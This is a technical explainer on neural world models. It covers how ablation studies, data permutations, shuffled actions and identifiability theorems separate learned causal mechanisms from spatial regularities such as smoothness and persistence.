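# Causal structure and spatial regularities in predictive world models, and how ablation studies tell them apart

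## What world models predict, and what it means to learn a cause

A world model is a learned model of an environment that predicts how the environment will change, often in response to an action. Engineers use world models to test a robot's movements before the robot makes them, and game-playing programs use them for practice. Nearly all current world models are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters until its predictions match what came next in recorded examples.

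A network can become accurate by learning the rule that produces a change, such as the law by which a ball rebounds from a wall. It can also rely on patterns that hold most of the time whatever the rule is: most things stay put, moving things move smoothly, and things affect only their neighbours. The two approaches can give almost the same predictions on ordinary data, but their predictions differ when somebody changes the circumstances. This matters for any planner that has to compare actions nobody has yet tried. Researchers tell the two apart with ablations, experiments that remove or destroy one component, input or property of the data and measure what changes.

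### Encoder, predictor and rollout

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, most of them irrelevant to what happens next. A latent world model compresses such an observation into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts future latent states. The encoder network turns the observation at time t, often together with a few earlier ones, into the latent state z(t). The predictor takes z(t) and the action a(t) and estimates the next latent state. To look further ahead, the model repeatedly feeds its latest estimate back into the predictor with the next action. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls such an imagined sequence a rollout and keeps the word "trajectory" for a sequence that really took place. Errors in one estimate carry into the next, so a rollout is usually a harder test than a single step.

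*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that plans in this way. The planner starts with random action sequences, uses the model to predict the result of each one, and gradually shifts towards those whose final latent state is closest to the encoding of a goal image. It then carries out the first few actions, takes a new observation and plans again.

Training needs a predictive objective, a loss that rewards accurate prediction of the next observation, token or latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the form that many latent world models share roughly as follows:

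loss = ‖f(z(t), a(t)) − z(t+1)‖² + λΩ

Here f is the predictor and z(t+1) is the encoder's output for the next observation. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and the encoded next state, averaged over the recorded transitions. The second term, Ω with a weight λ, is meant to prevent representation collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image. The predictor can then reduce the distance to zero by repeating those numbers, but the latent state carries no information. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) lists the usual remedies. A slowly updated copy of the encoder can supply the targets, with no training signal flowing back through them. Alternatively, a penalty on variance and covariance can keep the latent states spread out, or a different penalty can push their distribution toward a Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions.

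Three models that recur in this literature differ mainly in what else they must predict. DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023) must reconstruct the input image and predict the reward from its latent state, which it could not do if that state were constant. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, *TD-MPC2*, 2023) drops the reconstruction and predicts the next latent state, the reward and the sum of future rewards. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the encoding of a future or hidden observation instead of its pixels. LeWorldModel, a JEPA trained without rewards, uses only the squared distance and one Gaussian penalty. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), which credits the JEPA idea to Yann LeCun, explains that pixels are left out because a model that had to reproduce everything would use capacity on details that don't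 affect any decision.

An encoder can avoid collapse and still lose the information that governs the dynamics. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that most remedies for collapse constrain overall statistics such as variance and covariance, and an encoder can meet those constraints without keeping this information. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, encoders with standard protection against collapse still mix tipped cups with upright ones, so a planner that steers by distance in the latent space mixes them up too.

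Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set a stricter standard. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, for every state and action, the model's prediction from the encoded state must match the encoding of the actual next state. Second, different states of the world must always get different codes. Training enforces the first condition only on recorded transitions, and only on average. High rewards don't guarantee faithfulness either, since on three simple control problems DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn them while their latent rollouts went wrong within a few steps.

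### Causes, interventions and rules that stay the same

Causal structure means which variables affect which others and by what rule. Knowing it lets one predict the effect of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) uses the example of umbrellas. Seeing open umbrellas is good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Similarly, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, but bringing in more storks would not change that rate. A purely statistical model can predict very well while conditions stay the same and still be arbitrarily wrong after an intervention.

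A world model that takes actions as input has some interventions to learn from, but only on things the actions can affect. For example, thousands of recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks contain many different pushes, but the table's friction may be the same in all of them.

Another sign that a rule is causal is that it still holds when circumstances change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this property to look for causal models. Its method takes data from several experimental settings and keeps every model whose accuracy is the same in all of them. With high probability the causal model is among those kept, but others may be too, so a model that stays equally accurate across a few settings is not necessarily causal. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes what should stay the same as a mechanism,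 which is a set of entities together with the transformation that acts on them, and which can be reused across systems. On this account, a change in conditions affects only a few mechanisms. For example, moving a wall changes where a ball bounces but not the law that governs the bounce.

Identifiability is the question of whether the data and objective are enough, in principle, to determine the true variables. It has its own mathematical literature.

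### Smoothness, locality and the persistence baseline

The alternative to causal structure is spatial regularity, a statistical pattern of position that helps prediction without giving the rule. Smoothness means that nearby points, or successive moments, have similar values. Locality means that the next state of a place depends only on what is near it in space or time. A network may learn either property from its data or get it from an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the architecture, the input format or the training method. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that an input format can easily remove smoothness. An earlier experiment on planetary orbits had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code. At the start of training, two neighbouring positions were therefore no more related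 in the network than two at opposite ends of the solar system.

The crudest regularity is that little changes from one moment to the next. The persistence baseline predicts that nothing will change, and in video it is hard to beat. Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, gave several pretrained models a clip of household video and eleven candidate continuations from the same recording, over 27,000 trials. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. As a control, he ran each model again with its predictor switched off, so that it chose the candidate most like what it had just been shown. The larger of two versions of V-JEPA 2, a JEPA for video, found the right continuation in 43.7% of trials, only slightly more than its control's 39.6%. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 scored 73.6%, against 44.4% for its control. At a horizon of one second, the smaller V-JEPA 2 did worse than its control, scoring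 45.2% against 50.0%.

Unlike the headline score, the comparison with persistence isolates what the predictor contributes. But a predictor can beat persistence without having learned any cause, as a toy example shows.

### A ball between two walls

Suppose a ball moves along a line in steps of 0.1 between walls at 0 and 1. Its positions run 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then back down. The predictor 2x(t) − x(t−1) adds the ball's last displacement to its current position and does not account for the walls. From 0.4 and 0.5 it correctly predicts 0.6. From 0.9 and 1 it predicts 1.1, but the ball bounces back to 0.9. The ball touches a wall once every ten steps, so the predictor is wrong at every bounce and right on the other nine steps.

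The extrapolator's average error barely reflects this. Its error at a bounce is 0.2, whose square is 0.04, and spread over ten steps that makes a mean squared error of 0.004. The positions themselves have a variance of 0.085, so the extrapolator accounts for about 95% of the variation. Persistence is off by 0.1 at every step, which gives a mean squared error of 0.01, so the extrapolator is much better by the usual measure. At the bounces, however, its error is twice that of persistence. Moving the walls further apart makes bounces rarer, which can make the average error arbitrarily small even though the predictor contains no more information about walls. The failure is easier to see in a rollout, where the extrapolator is fed its own outputs and predicts that the ball goes through the wall and never comes back.

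Something close to this happens in real systems. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) took five agents that play the video game Pong, froze their world models and had an outside controller play inside them. In the rollouts, the ball vanished, reversed without cause or failed to bounce properly off the paddle. New players trained wholly inside the frozen models did badly in the real game. For the agent STORM, the average score fell from 18.7 points to −21, the lowest possible. The ball covers very few pixels, and giving those pixels extra weight in the loss improved the scores for four of the five models, though none came near the maximum of 21.

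Models that predict robot video have a similar weakness at the moment of contact. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, many of which push or drop the object. The best model's error in predicting the object's motion was only 10.4% lower than the error from copying the first frame, and two models did worse than copying. Part of the problem is that the loss is averaged over the whole frame, and contact takes up only a small part of it. A lack of relevant training data seems to matter more. For one of the models, further training on simulated grasps, nearly half of them from failed attempts, cut the error by about a quarter without changing the loss. Adding two loss terms, one of which weighted objects and their points of contact separately, brought the reduction to 28%.

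### Why a local rule can be the true one

A model that relies on smoothness and locality may still have learned the cause. The correct rule for the ball is to repeat the last displacement, or reverse it if a wall is in the way. This rule needs only the last two positions and the nearest wall, so it is as local as the extrapolator, and between the walls the two are identical. Much of physics has this form. In Newton's mechanics, over short enough time steps, a planet's next position depends on its current and previous positions but not on earlier ones. So if an ablation shows that a network depends on neighbouring values, the network may or may not have learned the mechanism.

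The alternatives are also more than two. Suppose a network has picked up that the ball's position always repeats after twenty steps. It predicts every bounce perfectly, and its rollouts never drift. Now move the right-hand wall to 0.7 and let the ball settle into its new, shorter cycle of fourteen steps:

| Predictor | Steps wrong, walls at 0 and 1 | Mean squared error | Steps wrong, right wall at 0.7 | Mean squared error |
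|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | all | 0.010 | all | 0.010 |
| Extrapolation | 1 in 10 | 0.004 | 1 in 7 | 0.006 |
| Repetition after 20 steps | none | 0 | 6 in 7 | 0.160 |
| Rebound rule, given the wall's position | none | 0 | none | 0 |

The repeating predictor is indistinguishable from the true rule before the change, but far worse than the naive extrapolator after it. So a trained network may have learned only regularities, as the extrapolator has; an accurate global description without the mechanism; or the mechanism itself, with the wall's position as a variable. Scoring the rare events separately or running long rollouts can reveal that a network has learned only regularities. Detecting a global description without the mechanism requires intervening or looking inside the network.

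Liu and colleagues found both of the more accurate outcomes in one architecture. They trained transformers, networks that compute each output from a window of earlier inputs, on simulated planetary orbits. They then used probes, small models that read a chosen quantity from a frozen network's internal state. With a window of 100 positions, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). With a window of two positions, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The long-window network had in effect fitted Kepler's ellipse to the whole past orbit, while the short-window network represented Newton's force. The difference is one of degree, because each network also encoded the other quantity fairly well. Probes also can't show whether a network's predictions depend on the quantities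 it encodes.

The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Someone choosing the model with the lowest error would have picked the network further from the mechanism. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

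## What an ablation can and cannot show

If a network's score does not drop after an ablation, the network either did not need the removed property or could get the same information another way. A drop has more possible explanations, because removing one property usually removes others. The network may have lost capacity, such as parameters that would have helped with any task. It may have lost information that every predictor needs, even one that uses the true rule. Or its inputs may now be unlike anything in its training data, which can make it fail for reasons unrelated to the removed property.

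Researchers ablate four things: the activations inside a trained network, its architecture, its training objective and the data.

### Activations in a trained network

Activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. Scrambling or zeroing some of them in a trained network shows whether that network's output depends on them. It doesn't show that the task requires them, because the later layers were never trained on activations altered this way.

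*Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2020) compared convolutional networks trained with and without spatial scrambling. The layers of these networks apply small filters to neighbouring positions, and the networks sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Randomly rearranging the positions in the last 30% of the layers lowered the accuracy of a network trained without scrambling from 74.10% to 23.49%. A second network, trained with the same scrambling, reached 74.07%. So the task did not need the positions in those layers, and the first network failed because scrambled activations were new to it.

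Scrambling the order of the feature channels, so that later layers could not tell one feature from another, gave a different result. Accuracy fell to 1.04%, no better than guessing. Training with the scrambling raised it to only 67.56%, so a loss of about 6.5 points remained even after the network had a chance to adapt.

### Architecture and context length

To ablate the architecture, researchers train a new network without the component. Since this network can adapt, a drop in performance shows that the component helps a network of this kind learn this task from this much data. Capacity is the usual confound, so researchers usually keep the number of parameters equal. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) compares two transformers of about 100,000 parameters on grids whose cells all change by one fixed local rule. The transformers differed only in their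 position encoding, which represents each cell's location. On a known rule, the transformer that numbered the cells in reading order scored 39.1 out of 100, while the one that encoded rows and columns separately scored 100. Reading order places vertically adjacent cells a whole row apart, which is a more plausible explanation for the gap than capacity.

An architecture ablation can also remove less than it appears to. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and attaches a position embedding to each. For one such network, *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports that removing the embeddings lowered accuracy by only 1.6%, while moving almost every pixel, in the same way for all images, lowered it by up to 25.2%. Without the embeddings, each patch still has its pixels in the right order, so the small drop does not show that spatial arrangement hardly matters.

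Shortening the context window removes information, so the higher error of Liu and colleagues' two-position orbit network does not measure how good its rule was.

### Loss terms

Dropping a term from the objective shows what that term contributes at a given capacity. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, ran this kind of ablation on artificial observations of 102 numbers each. Two are a position that each action shifts by a known amount, and the other 100 are fresh noise at every step. They trained encoders with a reconstruction loss, with a temporal loss that favors latent states that are predictable from the previous state and action, or with both.

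With 100 numbers in the latent state, reconstruction alone gave latent states no easier to predict than the raw observations. The temporal loss alone cut the errors for the position and the next latent state by a factor of about 100, but the latent state held little else. With both losses, the encoder kept nearly as much of the observation as with reconstruction alone, and the next latent state was almost 50 times easier to predict. All 102 numbers in the observation vary about equally, so encoding the two that follow a rule lowers the reconstruction loss no more than encoding any other two. Reconstruction alone therefore recovers those two only when the latent state is nearly as large as the observation.

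Changing the training objective can also give a model new information. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes a small JEPA whose predictor has one fixed term and one that scales with the action. After ordinary training, in which the target is the encoding of the recorded future, the action term was only about 3% as large as the fixed one, so the model predicted nearly the same future whatever the action. When the targets were replaced with the results of restarting a simulator from the same state with newly drawn actions, the two terms became equal in size. In this model at least, the ordinary target does not force the predictor to use actions. But the second version also learned from simulated outcomes that the first did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra data.

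### Four datasets that cross rule and smoothness

Shuffling data or replacing it with noise tends to destroy both the rule and the regularities. To tell them apart, an ablation study needs some datasets with only the rule and others with only the regularities.

The ball from the earlier example is a single lit pixel on a strip of eleven. It moves one pixel per frame and turns back at either end. This is the dataset of ordinary motion, which has both a rule and spatial smoothness.

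In the second dataset, the eleven pixels are rearranged by one random permutation, which is the same for every frame. This preserves the rule, since any two successive frames still determine the next, and anyone who knew the permutation could undo it. But the light now jumps around the strip, so the spatial smoothness is gone. A new permutation for each frame would destroy the rule as well.

The third dataset consists of random brightness patterns that are smooth across the strip and change slowly:

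x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + 0.31 e(t+1)

Here e is a new smooth random pattern in each frame, with the same variance as x. Slow fading is the only thing to learn. A pattern that slid sideways at a constant speed would be unsuitable, because sliding is a rule the model could learn. The fourth dataset is white noise, in which every pixel of every frame is independent of all the others.

An idealised rule learner finds whatever function of the past frames determines the next one, wherever the relevant pixels are. An idealised regularity learner predicts that an object will repeat its last displacement, or that little will change. Either learner predicts the average if it finds nothing useful.

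| Dataset | Rule | Spatial smoothness | Rule learner | Regularity learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion | present | present | all frames right | 9 frames in 10 right |
| Same frames, one fixed permutation | present | absent | all frames right | 1 frame in 22 right |
| Drifting random patterns | absent | present | 90% of variance explained | 90% of variance explained |
| White noise | absent | absent | 0% of variance explained | 0% of variance explained |

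The figure of 1 in 22 is an average over all permutations. The extrapolator is right only when two successive jumps have the same length and direction. Always predicting the same pixel would do better, since that can be right one time in ten.

White noise alone cannot distinguish the two learners, because it contains nothing for either to learn. A network that fails on noise may have learned the rule of ordinary motion, its regularities or nothing at all. The drifting patterns don't distinguish the learners either, but they show how high a score smoothness can produce without any rule. Persistence leaves 10% of their variance unexplained, and the best possible predictor leaves 9.75%. A model that explains 90% of the variance in a real video may therefore have learned only that successive frames are similar. Comparing ordinary with permuted frames distinguishes the learners most clearly, provided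 that a new network is trained on each. Showing permuted frames to a network that has only seen ordinary ones would cause the same problem as scrambling the activations.

A fixed permutation removes smoothness in space but not in time, since every pixel keeps its own history. Persistence, which predicts the next frame by copying the current one, therefore scores exactly the same before and after the permutation. This doesn't matter on the strip, because the light leaves its pixel at every step and persistence is always wrong. In real video, where most pixels barely change, a network can score well on permuted frames just by copying, so its score needs to be compared with persistence on both the original and permuted datasets.

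The design also can't detect a global description, since a network that has learned the twenty-frame cycle is perfect on both kinds of motion.

### Networks that need neighbours

A network may be able to learn rules and still fail on permuted frames. A convolutional network starts by combining adjacent pixels, but after a permutation, pixels that were adjacent may be at opposite ends of the image. The network also applies the same filters everywhere so that what it learns in one place carries over to the rest, and the permutation makes this sharing useless.

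*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) shows the effect on handwritten digits, applying the same permutation to all training and test images. A convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on the natural images, but on the permuted ones it learned later and stayed consistently worse. A fully connected network, in which every input feeds every unit of the first layer, did almost equally well on both. It had only the last layers of the convolutional network, yet it outperformed the full network on permuted digits throughout training. The permuted images therefore held enough information to recognise the digits, and the extra layers made performance on them worse.

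These are classification results, but the same control works for prediction. If a fully connected network learns the permuted motion and a convolutional one does not, the architecture is the cause. If both fail, the cause may still be a shortage of data, because each connection between distant pixels has to be learned separately. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a more graded test, comparing a convolutional network with one built from fully connected layers under two permutations. One rearranges whole patches and the pixels inside them, and the other scatters pixels across the entire image. A network that performs well under the first but not the second needs related pixels to be in the same patch, but not in any particular order.

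### Shuffled actions

For models that take actions, the most common data ablation is to swap each action for one from another recording and see whether the predictions get worse. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, report several such tests. They sort candidate futures by closeness to the prediction and record the average rank of the true one, so lower is better:

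| Task | Trained without actions | Correct actions | Shuffled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhyRE (simulated physics) | 172.6 | 31.3 | 173.9 |
| LIBERO-10 (robot arm) | 80.9 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| PushT (pushing an object) | 179.9 | 349.9 | 547.7 |

On iPhyRE the whole benefit depends on having the right action. On PushT the network clearly uses its actions, since shuffling them hurts, but it does worse than a network that never had any. On LIBERO-10 about four fifths of the improvement remains when the actions are wrong, so most of it must have another source. (Karim and Chlon's text describes shuffling as pushing this task below the no-action baseline, but their figures show otherwise.)

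Karim and Chlon argue that even a clean result like the one on iPhyRE shows only that the network uses the action channel. Shuffling supplies the wrong command, which lowers the performance of any network that uses commands, whether or not it has learned what they mean independently of how they are written. To test whether a network had learned this, they kept the commands and changed the notation. A robot's movement can be written as target joint positions or as offsets from the current ones, and subtraction converts one into the other. A network trained on target positions chose the correct action out of 32 in 53.1% of cases, but in only 15.4% when the same commands were written as offsets.

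This test rules out lost information as the explanation, since each notation can be recovered almost perfectly from the other once the robot's state is known. The network had never seen offsets, however, so unfamiliar inputs could still explain the result, as the paper acknowledges. A person who had not been told about the change of notation would also make mistakes. The test does show that what the network learned about its actions is tied to one format, which a shuffle would not have revealed.

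Shuffling actions also combines the effect of removing the correct action with the harm done by supplying a false one. *UWM-JEPA* reports these effects separately for the version trained on simulated outcomes, on a task of identifying which way a hidden object was moving. Accuracy was 77.0% with correct actions, 73.3% with none, 68.5% with shuffled ones and 63.9% with wrong ones. Removing the actions lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and replacing them with wrong ones lowered it by 13.1.

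If shuffling the actions doesn't change the prediction error, the reason may be that the images don't show the actions' effects. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) trained small JEPAs on simulated soft objects and found that replacing the actions changed the prediction error by less than 0.04%. But when the simulator was restarted from the same state with a different action, 41.5% of the resulting images were identical to the originals. The object had moved, typically by less than a thousandth of a pixel, so no network could have detected the difference from the images.

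Subramanian then looked only at the 579 transitions where the difference was most visible. Measured in squared distance, the typical change in the prediction was 0.5% of the change in the encoded target in one training run and 2.2% in another. To check whether the predictor was simply unresponsive, a further control shifted the latent state by as much as the target had moved. This changed the prediction 190 times as much as changing the action did in the first run and 53 times as much in the second, so the predictor responded to its state but responded little to its actions.

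### Matched controls in InfluenceField

In *InfluenceField*, Yang, Wang and Huang (2026) combine several of these controls. They add a module of the same name to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about videos. The module lays a 14 by 14 grid over the picture, estimates how strongly each cell influences every other, and uses this graph of influences to roll the grid's features forward. Two extra losses are meant to give the graph causal content. One rewards the module for giving the same result when only irrelevant features, such as the background, change. The other compares the module's rollouts with a simulator's output after an intervention.

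On CausalVQA, a set of 793 questions about videos, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 67.4%. The controls divide up this gain of 13.1 points:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 54.3% |
| With an ordinary transformer block of matched size and computing cost | 59.1% |
| With the module, but no causal losses | 61.4% |
| The same, with the altered-background images as ordinary training data | 62.9% |
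| Full training, but interventions paired with the wrong outcomes | 64.0% |
| Fully trained, graph made symmetric at test time | 63.8% |
| Fully trained, graph transposed at test time | 59.3% |
| Fully trained, graph replaced by a random one at test time | 57.8% |
| Full model | 67.4% |

Added capacity accounts for 4.8 points of the 13.1-point gain, more than a third. The module's architecture adds 2.3 points and the causal losses add 6.0, although some of that 6.0 comes from exposure to more varied images. A reader who saw only the full model compared with the original would have credited the whole gain to causal structure.

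The version with mismatched outcomes tests another explanation for the benefit, that any training on simulated interventions helps. It scores 64.0%, about the same as the model with no intervention loss (64.3%), so the benefit depends on learning which intervention led to which outcome.

Changing the graph at test time is an activation ablation, so it can lower accuracy just by giving the model unfamiliar inputs. This probably explains part of the damage from a random graph, since the model then does worse than a version with an ordinary transformer block, which never had a graph. Transposing the graph, which reverses the direction of every influence, is more informative because its effects are selective. Accuracy fell by 11.1 points on planning questions and 8.3 on counterfactual ones, but only 1.8 on descriptive ones, which general disruption should also have affected.

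The model evidently uses the directions it has learned, but they could still be wrong. Yang and colleagues separately checked whether learned directions were correct, using a simulator with 64 locations and a known graph. On a scale where 1 means every link is correct, the learned graph scored 0.16 when training included no interventions and 0.91 when it included one at every location. They also prove, for a linear version of the system, that many different graphs can perfectly fit recordings made without interventions.

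## When prediction determines the causal variables in theory

Yang and colleagues proved that many graphs can fit the same recordings. More generally, a model can predict perfectly and still have the wrong rule, or a rule that uses the wrong variables. Identifiability theorems give conditions on the data and the objective under which neither error is possible. They usually assume unlimited data and a training run that finds the lowest possible loss, so they describe the best that training could achieve.

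### A hidden coin

Suppose a hidden fair coin controls two lamps, X and Y. Heads turns both on and tails turns both off. In the recorded data, Y is always on when X is on, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1, and a network that predicts Y from X never makes a mistake. Then somebody switches X on by hand. The coin still controls Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5, where "do" marks a value set from outside. The network still predicts that Y is on and is wrong half the time.

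Two other wirings produce exactly the same records:

| Wiring | Chance that Y is on when the records show X on | Chance that Y is on after someone switches X on | Chance that X is on after someone switches Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin controls both lamps | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The coin controls X, and X controls Y | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The coin controls Y, and Y controls X | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An experiment on each lamp can distinguish these wirings, but recordings cannot, however many there are. Statisticians call it confounding when a common cause produces the correlation, as in the first wiring.

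### Rotated variables

With the lamps, the variables are known and only the links between them are in doubt. A latent world model also has to find the variables. Suppose the world has two, z₁ and z₂, which both follow the same equation:

z′ = 0.9 z + 0.44 η

Here z′ is the next value and η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1, which keeps the variance of z at 1 too. The best prediction is 0.9z, with a mean squared error of 0.19 for each variable, or 0.38 in total.

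An encoder could instead output the mixtures u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Rotation does not change the distribution of independent Gaussian noise with equal variance, so the mixtures follow the same equation and the total error is still 0.38. But if z₁ and z₂ are the positions of two unconnected objects, a push on one object changes both u₁ and u₂. A low prediction error therefore does not show which quantities can change separately.

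The ambiguity remains even when the variables change at different speeds. If z₂ keeps only 0.5 of its value at each step, the next value of u₁ is 0.7u₁ + 0.2u₂ plus noise. A predictor that can use both coordinates has a total error of 0.94, the same as with the true variables. The mixtures increase the error, to 1.02, only if the predictor must forecast each coordinate from its own past alone.

### What LeJEPA recovers

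Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that in one kind of world a rotation or reflection is the only ambiguity left. LeJEPA is a way of training a JEPA that pulls the codes of two related observations together, for example two nearby video frames, while pushing the distribution of all codes towards a Gaussian with independent coordinates. It has no predictor, so its main loss is simply the error of persistence in the latent space:

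loss = average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

Here h maps the true latent variables, through the image, to the code. The theorem's general assumptions are that each latent variable evolves independently of the others, that the statistics do not change over time, and that the next value is a function of the current one plus independent noise. The main result also assumes that the variables are Gaussian and follow the equation above, with any correlation ρ between 0 and 1 in place of 0.9. With N variables and a Gaussian code, the loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and only h(z) = Qz reaches this minimum, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

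The proof uses Hermite polynomials to split each coordinate of the code into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. The correlation between successive values is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A coordinate with a tenth of its variance in the quadratic part and the rest in the linear part then has a correlation of 0.891, compared with 0.9 for a purely linear one. The Gaussian constraint fixes the code's variance, so the encoder can't compensate by shrinking the code, and any nonlinear distortion raises the loss.

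In this world, a learner that prefers slowly changing variables finds the true ones, because they are assumed to be the slowest-changing functions of the state. But the world has almost no causal structure to learn, since no variable affects another. A moving ball breaks the independence assumption, because its next position depends on its velocity.

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet the three general assumptions, only Gaussian ones give the linear guarantee. In the others, the slowest function of a variable still rises with the variable, but not linearly. The variable itself is the slowest function only if its average pull back towards the mean is proportional to its distance from the mean. With constant noise, only a Gaussian variable does this. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, object that the physical world does not keep returning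 to an average. Klindt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by arguing that the variables relevant to a task often sum many smaller ones, which tends to make them Gaussian, though they concede that this argument is not evidence.

Their own test on a simulated arm with two joints shows how much the data matter. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian and trained on highly correlated pairs, a linear readout of the code recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95. When they instead used recordings of an agent that had learned to control the same arm, successive frames gave an R² of 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other. Frames eight steps apart gave the best balance, 0.80 and 0.78. The recorded angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds and the angles wrapped around, so the test can't show which violation of the theory's assumptions lowered R².

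Imperfect training is a smaller problem. For two variables with ρ = 0.9 and perfectly uncorrelated codes of unit variance, the recovery error is at most about 6% of the variance when the loss is 5% above the minimum. This bound still assumes a Gaussian world and leaves out the predictor that models such as LeWorldModel have. Adding a predictor hardly changed the recovery in a test with eight variables, but a flexible predictor could in principle compensate for a distorted encoder.

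The leftover rotation does not harm a planner that minimises the distance to an encoded goal image, because rotation preserves distances and so the planner ranks outcomes in the same order. The general planning theorem requires costs that stay the same under any rotation of the state, which *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes as a strong assumption. A cost that depends on the height of one object would not meet it.

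### Why the actions have to vary

LeJEPA's theorem does not cover actions. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) add actions to a linear Gaussian world, where the next state is Az + Ba plus noise, with z the current state and a the action. They ask when training recovers the matrices A and B as well as the state.

One of the conditions for recovering the causal variables is that the least predictable variable must be more predictable than the square of the most predictable one. Suppose the current state and action account for 90% of the variance in one variable's next value and 50% in another's. The condition fails because they account for 81% of the variance in the square of the first variable, which is more than 50%. An encoder whose coordinates only had to be uncorrelated could then lower its loss by encoding both the first variable and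 its square, and dropping the second variable. This resembles slow-feature collapse, in which an encoder keeps the background and loses what moves. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments the recovery error changed smoothly as the variables crossed the boundary.

The other condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. Suppose the true rule is z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a plus noise, and a controller always chooses a = z. Then a model without the action (z′ = 0.9z plus noise) fits every recording as well as the true rule does, and so does one without the state (z′ = 0.9a plus noise).

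A little randomness in the controller makes the true rule the only optimum, but training may still end far from it. If the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, some predictors' error on freely varied actions is 1/σ² times their excess error on the recordings. With σ = 0.1, a predictor with an excess error of 0.001 in training can have an error of 0.1 on freely varied actions. Skilled operators and trained agents tend to respond to the same situation in nearly the same way, so σ may be small in their recordings. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, models trained on such data predicted the results of the controller's usual actions accurately and those of other actions badly. Planning improved sharply as the actions became more varied.

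Even when both conditions hold, every rotation of the state reaches the same minimum loss. The model correctly predicts the effect of any action, but its coordinates may not match the world's separate variables.

### How actions can separate the variables

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) gives conditions that remove the rotation. In its setting, latent variables can affect one another from one step to the next, and the action can change the rule each variable follows. The training objective combines the log-likelihood of the next code with a reward for high-entropy codes, which keeps the encoder from discarding information. At the optimum, each coordinate of the code corresponds to one true variable, though in an unknown order and possibly stretched.

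The two rotated variables show why actions help. Suppose one action gives z₁ a noise variance of 4 and z₂ a variance of 1, and another action does the reverse. In the mixed coordinates, both noise variances are 2.5 under either action, but the noises are correlated, positively under one action and negatively under the other. A predictor that treats the noises as independent therefore has a log-likelihood about 0.22 lower per step on the mixed variables than on the true ones. If the noise variances were the same under every action, an encoder could rescale the variables to have equal noise variance before mixing them, and the difference would disappear.

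The formal condition is demanding because it requires 2d + 1 actions for d variables, or eleven actions for five variables. Each action gives 2d numbers, the slope and curvature of the log-probability of each variable's next value. With one action as the reference, the changes in these numbers under the other 2d actions must be linearly independent.

When the noise is Gaussian, the curvature depends only on the noise variance. Actions that shift the expected outcome without changing its uncertainty therefore leave the curvature unchanged, and the condition fails. This happens in Zhang and colleagues' linear world, where the rotation remains. A motor command that moves an arm further without changing how predictable the movement is would also fail the condition. In simulations, recovery worsened when actions could change only the mean or only the variance.

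Liu, Huang and Shi implement the theory as action-modulated JEPA (A-JEPA), which predicts a mean and a variance for each coordinate and lets both depend on the action. Instead of using the entropy term, the model learns to assign low probability to futures from other recordings. To score the model, they match each true variable with one learned coordinate and average the rank correlations. This score rose from 0.857 with five distinct actions to 0.959 with fifty.

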